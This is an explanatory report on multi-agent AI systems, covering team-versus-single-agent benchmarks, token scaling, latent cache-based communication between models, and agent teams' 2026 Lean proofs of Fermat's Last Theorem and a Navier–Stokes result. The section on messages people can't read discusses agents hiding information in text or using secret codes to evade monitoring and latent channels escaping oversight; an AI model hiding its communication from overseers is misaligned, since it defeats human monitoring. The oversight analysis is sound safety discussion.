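| Task | One agent | Independent agents | Agents with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
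| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Crafting in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

These are relative changes, so teams with a manager succeeded 63 per cent of the time in financial research. The average change across all tasks and all four kinds of team was −0.3 per cent.

The financial questions were easy to divide. One agent could look at news, another at company filings and a third at operations, and the manager could combine what they found. In *Minecraft*, an agent making a wall had to look up the recipe, put the materials in place and craft the wall. The team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting agent was necessary.

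Kim and colleagues estimate that teams start to do harm when a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is only a rough guide, because six sets of tasks are too few to separate the effect of a high success rate from that of other features, such as steps that must happen in order. There were also exceptions, such as office tasks, where single agents succeeded most often but agents that talked to one another without a manager still raised the success rate by 6 per cent.

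They also report that errors were amplified by a factor of 17 when agents worked independently and about four when they had a manager. These figures estimate extra work from tokens. But failed tasks increased by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues' results are compatible with Park and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues gave a single agent as many steps as the whole team, while Park and colleagues' main tests gave every team member a full allowance. When Park and colleagues divided one agent's allowance among five, the team did worse, as teams with a divided budget often did in Kim and colleagues' tests.

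These results also fit the 45 per cent guideline. Teams helped on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where single agents solved fewer than 1 per cent, but didn't beat separate agents on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, where single agents solved about half.

The experiments also chose answers differently. Kim and colleagues joined the independent agents' answers without checking which was best. Best@k counts a success by any agent, which is realistic only if someone can recognise the successful answer. The 70 per cent loss in *Minecraft* therefore shows how badly a team can do when nobody compares the results, and is not evidence against making several separate attempts and checking them.

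Agents also had more to learn from one another in some tasks than in others. A *Minecraft* recipe takes a few steps, and once one agent has looked it up, a teammate has little to add. The packing task took hours of improvements, each of which made the next possible.

Teams can waste good advice if they have no reliable way to judge it. According to Park and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) found that agents compromised between expert and non-expert opinions. Even telling a team which member was best didn't always prevent this. For example, if an expert estimates that a repair will take 12 days and three other agents say 20, averaging gives 18. The agents in those tests had no scores for their answers, whereas agents working on a packing program could use its score to see whose idea worked.

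### The price of finishing sooner

A single agent may be able to do the same work as a successful team with fewer tokens. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) describes an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent for the same performance. Each of the four wrote about half as many tokens as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could finish in about half the time.

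More generally, if n agents each write as many tokens as one agent would, Ord treats the result as equivalent to giving a single agent n^λ times as many tokens. He estimates that ten agents are worth three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. For the same performance,

speedup = n^λ

total tokens = n^(1 − λ) times as many as one agent

If λ is 0.5, a hundred agents could finish ten times faster and would use ten times as many tokens. If λ is 0.7, they could finish about 25 times faster and would use four times as many.

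*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in its tests of application development, each agent used the fewest tokens when there were about eight agents. With more agents, coordination increased the tokens each one used, and the total kept rising.

Some teams are slower than a single agent. *Many Multi-Agent Systems Are a Workaround, Not a Destination* describes research by Li (2026) at the University of British Columbia that turned teams into single agents with a set of skills. The single agents used 53.7 per cent fewer tokens and cut waiting time by 49.5 per cent, with results of similar quality.

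A team can also look more efficient than it is because it searches more widely. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates teams and measures separately the share of possible steps they complete and the best result they find. The distinction matters in an Anthropic test that Park and colleagues cite, where agents that coordinated found more security flaws than agents working separately, but also used more tokens and searched more of the software. In the part that both groups searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

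### Speed or ability?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that adding agents increases speed more than intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. He thinks gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop. He is responding to the idea that huge numbers of agents could repeatedly speed up AI progress by doing research and building better AI systems. He accepts that the data are limited and expects to revise his view as more arrive.

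The LP85 result is evidence against a strong version of this argument, since five agents usually solved the game, while one agent with the same total number of actions rarely or never did. Teams also beat the best single-agent results on the packing and digit tasks. But teams of five couldn't solve 21 of the 25 games, and newer models now solve the benchmark easily, so a better model helped much more here than extra copies of an old one.

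Park and colleagues tested teams of at most five agents, and they note that returns may diminish beyond that. We can't infer much about a million agents from teams this small, whatever the results. Even for the run of about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes equations, we can't tell whether having more agents helped without a comparison with fewer agents using as many tokens.

Speed may also matter more for AI research than Naam's distinction suggests, because faster research could produce a more capable model sooner. Clark reports that Ord had hoped λ would be lower, since the value he found makes an explosive increase in AI capabilities more likely. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that the outcome depends partly on how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel research.

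Some evidence suggests that newer models are better at working together. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes a hidden-profile test in which Anthropic divided the evidence among four agents. Most model families chose correctly in 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while Mythos 5 did so in about 85 per cent. A single agent with all the evidence was still right nearly every time.

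## Agents that share internal state instead of text

An agent that posts a finding in a shared folder has to put it into words, and its teammates have to read those words. Agents could skip both steps by passing each other some of the numbers a model computes internally. Researchers call this latent communication.

### What text leaves out

For each token in its context, a language model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that it updates layer by layer. It turns the last token's final hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one token. Suppose an agent has written "The server failed because of its", and the model gives "disk" a probability of 52 per cent and "network" 45 per cent. If the software picks "disk", another agent that reads the message can't tell that "network" was nearly as likely unless the first agent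 says so.

In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of latent communication, Liu (2026) calculates that one token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can store over 40,000. Much of that capacity may hold nothing useful to the receiving agent. A copy of the same model that received everything the sender had read and written could also recompute the same hidden states. Text therefore loses the most information when the message is a summary or the receiver is a different model.

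Models already store part of their internal state as they work. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of them a list of numbers. To process a new token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of each token so far, and takes a weighted average of the values vᵢ:

result = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

This is the attention mechanism without a scaling constant. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Another copy of the model that receives this cache can continue the text without processing the earlier tokens itself.

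In the vaccine case, the agent with the temperature log could have passed its whole cache to the manager, which might then have noticed the problem with the clocks. But the software could also have given the manager the log itself. Either way, the manager would have had more material to attend to.

### Several copies writing into one cache

In a shared folder, agents see a teammate's work only when they open the file. Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025), in *Hogwild! Inference*, let copies of a model see each other's words as they write them. In their example, two workers called Alice and Bob have to calculate x² + x⁴ for x = 1, 2 and 3. Bob offers to do 1 and 3, Alice agrees to do 2, and they start. The method works as follows:

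1. Each worker writes a token, and the software adds its keys and values to that worker's part of a common cache.
2. When the workers write their next tokens, each attends to the task, the shared history and both unfinished paragraphs.
3. When a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of the shared history.
4. Every thousand tokens, the software makes one worker consider whether it is doing redundant work.

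Each worker's context ends with its own unfinished paragraph, so the same token has different positions for Alice and Bob. Most models represent position by rotating queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and position affects attention only through the difference between the two angles. A query at position 500 and a key at position 480 therefore give the same result as the same query at 20 and the same key at 0. This lets the software adjust the rotation of each new query to account for the different positions, without changing thousands of stored keys.

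With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on a single graphics chip, the speeds were:

| Workers | Tokens per second | Seconds to write 8,192 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3 | 417 |
| 2 | 36.1 | 228 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 121 |

More tokens help only if the workers don't repeat each other. On 817 difficult maths problems, teams were more accurate than one worker after the same number of sequential steps, and more accurate than copies that worked separately and pooled their solutions at the end. Rodionov and colleagues saw similar gains with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but the smallest model they tried, with 1.7 billion parameters, strayed from the task. In the version closest to ordinary messaging, workers could see only each other's finished paragraphs, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated their collaboration lower.

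The method needs identical weights and access to the model's internals, but no extra training. The workers still write in words, so a person can read everything they tell each other.

In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) extended the method to newer kinds of model and used it for watching video, playing games and monitoring computers. One copy can reason while another reports its progress to the user. In *LaneRoPE*, Cesa, Hehn and colleagues (2026) also let parallel attempts at a problem attend to each other, and found that this improved accuracy in maths when the length of each attempt was limited.

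### Translating one model's cache for another

Copies of a model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally can't, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains, because their layers and internal representations differ. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network, called a fuser, to translate. Both models read the same question. The software matches up their tokens and their layers, and at each layer the fuser computes an adjustment to the receiver's cache. In simplified notation,

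new cache = receiver's cache + gate × fuser(receiver's cache, sender's cache)

The gate is 1 at layers where the adjustment helps and 0 elsewhere. Fu and colleagues trained only the fuser, using 500,000 example conversations, and left both models unchanged.

They compared this with a text exchange in which the sender wrote a short analysis for the receiver. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender, both very small models, the percentage of right answers was:

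| Multiple-choice test | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Text | Cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 35.5 | 38.4 | 41.0 | 42.9 |
| Questions based on science facts | 39.2 | 45.6 | 44.0 | 52.6 |
| Harder science questions | 41.0 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 54.5 |
| Exams in Chinese | 32.0 | 40.2 | 35.9 | 41.8 |

On the general-knowledge test, exchanging text took 1.5 seconds per question, and exchanging caches took 0.4 seconds. The sender took 1.3 seconds to write its analysis, while the fuser ran in 0.09 seconds.

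The comparison favours the cache because the fuser was trained and the text exchange was not. Fu and colleagues also trained a fuser with a second copy of the receiver as the sender. This setup scored 42.2 per cent on general knowledge, so using a different model as the sender added less than one percentage point. On the other three tests, a different model added one or two points.

Every pair of models needs its own fuser, and both models have to read the same text. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) removes the second restriction by sending a summary of what the receiver doesn't already have. Its translator takes up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Fu and colleagues' fuser, and was 8.5 times as fast as using text when the models had read different things.

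### Reasoning without words

In Fu and colleagues' method, the sender's cache covers only the question. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, had agents pass on their reasoning too, without ever writing it down. Their system, LatentMAS, can run four copies of a model in sequence, as a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver:

1. The planner reads the question and computes a hidden state.
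2. Instead of picking a token, the software multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that makes it resemble the model's normal input, and feeds it back in. It repeats this up to 80 times.
3. The software puts the planner's cache, which covers the question and these wordless steps, in front of the critic's.
4. The critic and the refiner continue in the same way, and the solver writes the answer in words.

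The software calculates the matrix from the model's weights, so the method needs no training, but all the agents must have the same weights. With Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| | One agent | Text team | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 83.7% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Medical questions | 64.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |
| Programming | 76.8% | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| 2024 AIME | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Time for medical questions (seconds) | 1,360 | 4,142 | 1,420 |

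The gain on the AIME amounts to one problem out of 30. Across all the tests of teams working in sequence, LatentMAS was on average four times as fast as the text teams and 2.8 per cent more accurate. Zou and colleagues advertise a larger gain of up to 14.6 per cent, but that compares LatentMAS with a single agent.

By one calculation, a single reasoning step that produces no text in Qwen3-8B can hold as much information as 377 tokens of text. The gains are only a few per cent, which suggests that the receiving agents use very little of that information.

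### Swapping the messages

A receiver might do better simply because it has a longer cache or a trained fuser, whatever the message contains. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving LatentMAS receivers the cache from a different question. In one task, only the sender saw a list of four made-up facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel", and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. In others, the receiver could see the whole question. Qwen3-8B's scores were:

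| Cache the receiver got | Sender's private facts | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 100% | 75.2% |
| One from another question | 11% | 74.8% |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |

With private facts, the receiver clearly used the message. When it got the wrong cache, it scored below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because it usually gave the answer that fitted the other question. On the medical questions, having a cache helped, but it hardly mattered whether it was the right one. Perhaps the receiver benefited from the other agents' instructions, which are in the cache whatever the question. The right cache also made little or no difference on school maths and science questions. For the Qwen3 models, Cheng and colleagues could rule out a benefit as large as the 2.8 per cent improvement over text that Zou and colleagues report.

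A sender may have more to contribute on harder problems. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, found that LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's score on a set of competition maths problems by 15 percentage points. Of that gain, 8.3 points remained when the cache came from a different problem, and the other 6.7 depended on having the cache from the right problem. With Qwen3-8B, most of the gain remained when the cache was swapped for one from another problem.

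Fu and colleagues' fuser did worse in these tests. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *Draft-KV* that the fuser raised the receiver's score on the harder science questions by 15.4 points, but only 0.4 of those points depended on receiving the right message. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of private facts through the fuser, though it wasn't designed for their setup, in which the two models had read different texts.

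Wu and colleagues' own method sends the part of the cache that the sender produces while drafting an answer. On general knowledge questions, a receiver with half a billion parameters scored 37 per cent alone, 78 per cent with messages from Qwen3-8B, and 36 per cent with messages about other questions. The method also beat sending the same draft as text in 33 of 35 comparisons. This is good evidence that the content reaches the receiver, but much of that content may be the larger model's answer, which a user could have got by asking that model directly.

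Sharing a cache therefore seems most useful when agents hold different information, as in the hidden-profile tests. Even then, it may improve speed more than ability, since Qwen3-8B also answered every question correctly when Cheng and colleagues put the private facts in its prompt as text.

### Larger models and commercial products

The experiments that passed caches between agents used models of at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading ones. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) also points out that the message in LatentMAS keeps growing along a chain of agents, because each agent adds its cache to those before it, and proposes compressing the message. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from only one layer.

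Outside developers can't use these methods without access to a model's internals, but a company could use them with its own models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any company does. For example, some coding assistants let users redirect an agent while it is working, but Yakushev and colleagues note that the exact mechanism is undisclosed. Software also often reuses a cache just to avoid processing the same document twice. Liu treats that separately because it is meant to save computation, not to send a message.

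### Messages that people can't read

Keeping messages in words lets people and other programs check them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions and spotting signs of misalignment, partly because a model can't do some tasks without writing certain things down. In LatentMAS, a reviewer could read the question and the solver's text but nothing from the three agents in between. A second model could check the hour count in the vaccine case from a line of text, but to use a cache it would need the same weights as the first model or a trained translator.

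One reply is that written reasoning is already an incomplete record. Liu points out that choosing a token discards information about the alternatives the model considered and how uncertain it was. Agents might also learn to hide information in their text, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring itself could push them to use secret codes.

These are good reasons not to rely on text alone, but they don't make a channel without text any safer. Agents that communicate in text also have hidden states and caches, so an overseer with access to those can examine them along with the text, and removing the text leaves only the internals to examine.

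Researchers are working on ways to read these internal states. Zou and colleagues built a debugging mode that turns wordless steps into text, and *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes methods that partly recover a model's intermediate calculations. *KVMARK* (2026) adds a watermark to a cache to reveal tampering in transit, but the watermark can't show whether the original message was true.

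*Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes a method for detecting false content in cache messages. The method caught 93.1 per cent of the messages in which the researchers had substituted one fact, and wrongly flagged 5.07 per cent of the others. If one message in a thousand contained a false fact, only about one alarm in 55 would be genuine. A stricter setting caught 83.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 0.93 per cent, so about one alarm in 12 would be genuine at the same rate of false facts. The tests used simple synthetic facts passed between copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, and a long argument would be much harder to check this way.

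## Two large proofs written by teams of agents

A computer can check every step of a proof in Lean, which makes such a proof the opposite of a message that only another model can decode. In 2026, two teams of agents each produced an enormous proof whose final version was in Lean. One team proved Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had known to be true since the 1990s, and the other settled an open question about fluids.

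According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to fix. The version he published in 1995 is 129 pages long, and few people could check all of it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck": mathematicians rely on papers by people they know, or in journals they trust, because nobody can verify every result they use.

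Formalising a proof means rewriting it so that a computer can check it, which removes much of this reliance on trust. The work is slow because Lean needs every step, including the ones mathematicians skip as obvious, and only a small part of mathematics is already in Lean to build on. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with funding until 2029. In August 2026, agents running an internal model at Anthropic finished a complete formal proof of the theorem in 11 days.

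### A shared graph of statements

The first attempts at Anthropic failed. The agents had some early success, but they quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. According to DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, they also duplicated one another's work. Yet about 7 per cent of the final proof came from these attempts, which is roughly 700,000 lines excluding automatically generated code. The agents could evidently write usable proofs of small results before they had a good way to organise them.

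The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform designed by Tianyi Peng, now at Anthropic, and his collaborators at Columbia. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the platform keeps each statement separate from its proof. An agent can therefore use a statement in another proof before anyone has proved it.

Fermat's theorem itself can serve as an example. Suppose an agent posts three statements:

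- F: the equation has no solutions for any n above 2.
- A: it has no solutions when n is 4.
- B: it has no solutions when n is an odd prime, such as 3, 5 or 7.

The agent can immediately prove that F follows from A and B, because every whole number above 2 is a multiple of 4 or of an odd prime. For instance, 15 is a multiple of 3, and a¹⁵ is the same as (a⁵)³, so a solution for 15 would also give a solution for 3, which B rules out. Chen and colleagues call this kind of conditional proof a proof-sketch. One agent can now work on A and another on B without reading the argument about multiples. Once both succeed, the platform marks F as proved.

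B is still very hard, so agents split it again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the proof, which follows Wiles's. A solution to the equation would produce an unusual curve. One part of the argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a type of highly symmetrical function. Other parts show that no modular form of the required kind exists, so there can't be a solution. Each part depends on thousands of smaller statements.

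The platform stores the links between these statements as a graph, and agents can query it for unproved statements that are ready to work on. An agent that has lost most of its context can recover the state of the project from the graph, much as each agent in the Towers of Hanoi run could continue from a list of disks. Nobody can edit a statement after it is published, so an agent that relies on a lemma knows it won't change. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can check whether a result already exists before trying to prove it.

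On Prove2Me, each statement and its proof sit in a separate file that Lean can check alone. In an ordinary Lean project, changing one file can make Lean recheck every file that depends on it, and agents that edit the same files interfere with each other's work. An agent proving A on Prove2Me doesn't even have to download F.

Dozens of Claude agents worked on the proof from 7 to 17 August. They wrote about 6 billion tokens, and the finished proof has 13 million lines and 29,511 theorems, not counting about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. Each theorem took an average of about 200,000 tokens and 440 lines. The researchers wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal. Peng occasionally suggested priorities, with messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

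Agents were poor at predicting how long a step would take. On the tenth day, one agent handed another a step it had labelled "weeks". The second agent finished in two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part. The next evening, an agent proved the last open statement, and within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

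### Checking statements before proving them

Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it doesn't flag false statements. An agent can spend days trying to prove one, and a proof sketch that relies on it can't be completed. So before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written.

About an hour and a half before the end of the run, one agent caught an error in another agent's approval of a lemma. The second agent had argued, roughly, that two maps must be the same if they give the same result after multiplication by r. This reasoning works for ordinary numbers but fails on a clock, where doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock. It also fails for the objects in the lemma, because some of their points become zero when multiplied by r. After the objection, the second agent rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post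 a correction.

That same morning, an agent had approved another false lemma, and a second reviewer found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. The agents had different contexts and methods of checking, although they all had the same weights and might have been expected to share blind spots. Anthropic doesn't report how many false statements the reviewers missed, but a missed one could only waste time, since Lean would still keep it out of the proof.

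Chen and colleagues describe a more formal way for agents to correct one another. An agent can submit a disproof, which is a proof that a statement is false, and Lean checks it like any other proof. In a smaller project on the platform, one agent built an argument on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that branch. Lean's checks make disagreements about whether a step is valid much easier to settle than they were in the debates about long arguments, where both sides could know that an argument was wrong without being able to find the flaw.

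### A thousand agents and an ordinary database

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second run at Anthropic without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct it. One lead agent and 999 helpers, all running an early version of Fable 5.2, reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours.

| | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
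| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |
| Shared record | Prove2Me | SQL database and code repository |
| Human direction | occasional priorities | none during the run |

Each helper had its own virtual machine because when 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. A database can handle many agents writing at once, as can the numbered slots in Park and colleagues' shared folder. Agents submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

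The team did not start from nothing. It received:

- 60 statements to prove, consisting of the final theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description
- the definitions that those statements use
- 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved
- one sentence outlining the classical route

The researchers told the lead agent to split up the work and the helpers to expect assignments, but gave them no other advice on how to organise themselves. During the run, software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining.

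The 59 milestones partly replaced the graph used in August. Choosing milestones is hard because each must be true, useful for the final theorem and small enough to prove. The November run shows that agents can divide the work between given milestones without special software. It is much weaker evidence that they could have found the milestones themselves, although the August team built its own graph when given only a statement of the goal and some suggestions about priorities.

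DAPLab cites the August result as evidence that an agent's environment matters as much as the model. The failed attempts support this, since the agents did far better after they moved to Prove2Me. The November team, however, succeeded with general-purpose tools. The newer model may have been better at keeping track of the project, or the milestones and lemmas may have made that easier. Running the same model on the same starting material, with and without Prove2Me, would help separate these explanations.

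The second run was about nine times as fast as the first. It used about a third as many tokens and wrote them about three times as fast, at about 70 million an hour instead of 23 million. That increase in writing rate is modest for a team that grew from dozens of agents to 1,000. At 103 tokens a second, the speed of the released Fable 5.2, each agent could have written its average share of 2 million tokens in 5.4 hours. The agents therefore probably spent most of the second run's 28.7 hours on other things, such as waiting for Lean to check a file or for another agent to finish a lemma.

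The number of agents is also a poor guide to what a formal proof requires. Chen and colleagues list a project from earlier in 2026 that formalised a combinatorics textbook in 130,000 lines, using 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing. On Prove2Me, six agents produced 151,000 lines from a textbook on another subject, using two $200-a-month subscriptions. The smaller team had newer models and different software, and subscription prices aren't comparable with metered ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the difference is due to Prove2Me.

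### What Lean settles and what it leaves open

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from the axioms, so nobody has to trust the agents, their notes or their reviews of one another on that point. Someone still has to check whether the formal statement means what people intended and whether Lean itself works correctly.

A small slip can completely change a statement's meaning. Suppose an agent formalised Fermat's Last Theorem for natural numbers and typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is below zero, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it even though it isn't Fermat's Last Theorem.

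The final statement in the August proof is short enough for anyone who knows Lean to read. Anthropic also used it to derive the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. People did not have to check the thousands of intermediate statements in the same way, because even if agents define something oddly in the middle of the proof, the final theorem is still proved as long as Lean accepts the whole chain.

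Those definitions do matter to anyone who wants to use the intermediate results. The agents proved many famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and the project's documentation warns that none of these versions "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem".

For most other projects, a bigger problem is that a formal statement may not mean the same thing as the original. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43 per cent of the proved formal statements were faithful to the originals. Their remedy is to have people check only the main goal, its definitions and the most important lemmas. For a reader who doesn't know Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the original translates the formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and the reader compares that translation with the original.

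Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a bug in Lean that the security company found with the help of GPT-5.6. When a program asks for a one-byte piece of a text, starting far beyond the text's end, Lean's logical definition says the result is empty. But Lean's compiled code, which runs directly on the processor, returned the whole text. By using both, Trail of Bits could prove that an empty text was the same as one that wasn't empty.

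Anything follows from a contradiction. If a statement C is true, then "C or Fermat's Last Theorem" is true. If C is also false, Fermat's Last Theorem must be true. Trail of Bits used this to write a proof of the theorem that fit in a screenshot, and Lean displayed the check marks for a correct proof.

The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. The trick needs the command `native_decide`, which makes Lean trust the compiled code, and Lean lists this as an extra axiom. Users could be fooled if they looked only at the check marks, but they would notice the extra axiom if they asked for the list. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the developers fixed it in a test release of the next version.

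The August proof could not have used this trick, because it passed a check that allows only Lean's three standard axioms, one of several checks made after the run. Prove2Me had tested each proof separately against the statements it relied on, which does not rule out circular reasoning. If one agent proves A from B and another proves B from A, each proof is valid by itself, but together they prove neither A nor B.

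The morning after the run, the team at Anthropic recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. The next day it built them as a single Lean project, which would not compile if files depended on each other in a circle. The team then ran comparator, a tool that, according to Lean's documentation, takes the intended statement, the proof and a list of permitted axioms. Comparator confirmed that the proof was of the intended statement and used only permitted axioms, and it ran the whole proof through the kernel again. Nanoda, a separate version of the kernel written in another programming language, also accepted the whole proof, so an error in one kernel could let a false proof through only if the other had a similar error.

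### A problem nobody had solved

Agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem knew it was true and roughly why. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" of mathematics for this reason. OpenAI's agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations had no such guide, because nobody knew whether the answer was yes or no.

The equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, and with its density set to 1, they amount to

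f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

where u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f the outside force on it. The first two terms on the right give the acceleration of a small piece of fluid as it moves along. The other two come from differences in pressure and from friction. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time.

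One can easily choose a motion that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force needed to produce it, but this force normally becomes infinite too. To solve the problem this way, the terms on the right must grow without limit yet cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had come close, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They combined an infinite series of smooth flows into one that reached infinite speed, but the combined force was not smooth.

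OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the agents got past this obstacle:

1. On 1 September, researchers launched groups of agents on several famous problems. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. Agents could send messages only within their own group.
2. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. They proved that such a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force.
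3. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof.
4. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and put these into new prompts.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started. It is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks.
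6. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

The Fermat team could divide a known argument into pieces that all had to be proved, while the Navier–Stokes groups divided a search in which most attempts could fail as long as one succeeded. This makes the fourth step important. If groups never communicate, a failing group's useful ideas are lost, but if they communicate all the time, they may all settle on the same approach. Keeping the groups apart and then pooling their ideas is a compromise. It also gave people and Codex considerable influence over what each group knew, so the agents did not organise the whole search themselves.

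The two projects also used Lean differently. Lean checked each lemma as the August team worked, whereas OpenAI describes the formal proof as a separate stage after the discovery. OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement how agents judged which unfinished ideas were promising, which is much harder than checking a finished proof. Formal tools can help at this earlier stage, and Anthropic reports that Claude often writes partial Lean proofs to test its ideas when working on new results.

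### How much the agents communicated

While solving the Navier–Stokes problem, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, or about 48,000 tokens for every message. If there were 10,000 agents, then on average each wrote 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, or one every 20 minutes over the 88 hours.

We don't know how long the messages were, but if they averaged 500 tokens, they made up about 1 per cent of what the agents wrote. The rest was private reasoning, code and drafts. This is very different from a conversation, and it fits the mathematical result that agents do best when each can do a lot of work between messages.

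Even at 100 tokens each, the 2.7 million messages would come to 270 million tokens, 270 times what fits in a million-token context window. Each agent's own 13 million tokens would fill such a window 13 times. So the work was divided over time as well as between agents, and no agent could have had more than a small part of it in context at once.

The cost was high but not extraordinary for a large research project. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens written for all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. By the same method, Navier–Stokes accounts for about $6.5 million. The model used was an internal one, and Quanta Magazine quotes an OpenAI estimate of several million dollars.

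### Was such a large team necessary?

Writing 130 billion tokens so quickly required a large team, because one agent writing 100 tokens a second would take 41 years. But we can't tell from this whether the problem needed that many tokens, or whether the agents had to communicate to solve it.

Work by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, is some evidence that a smaller effort could get close. They had worked on related problems for almost a year with AI models, including Claude and Codex. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released their own proof that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. Quanta Magazine reported at the time that they said they also had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, but that it was still unverified.

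Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

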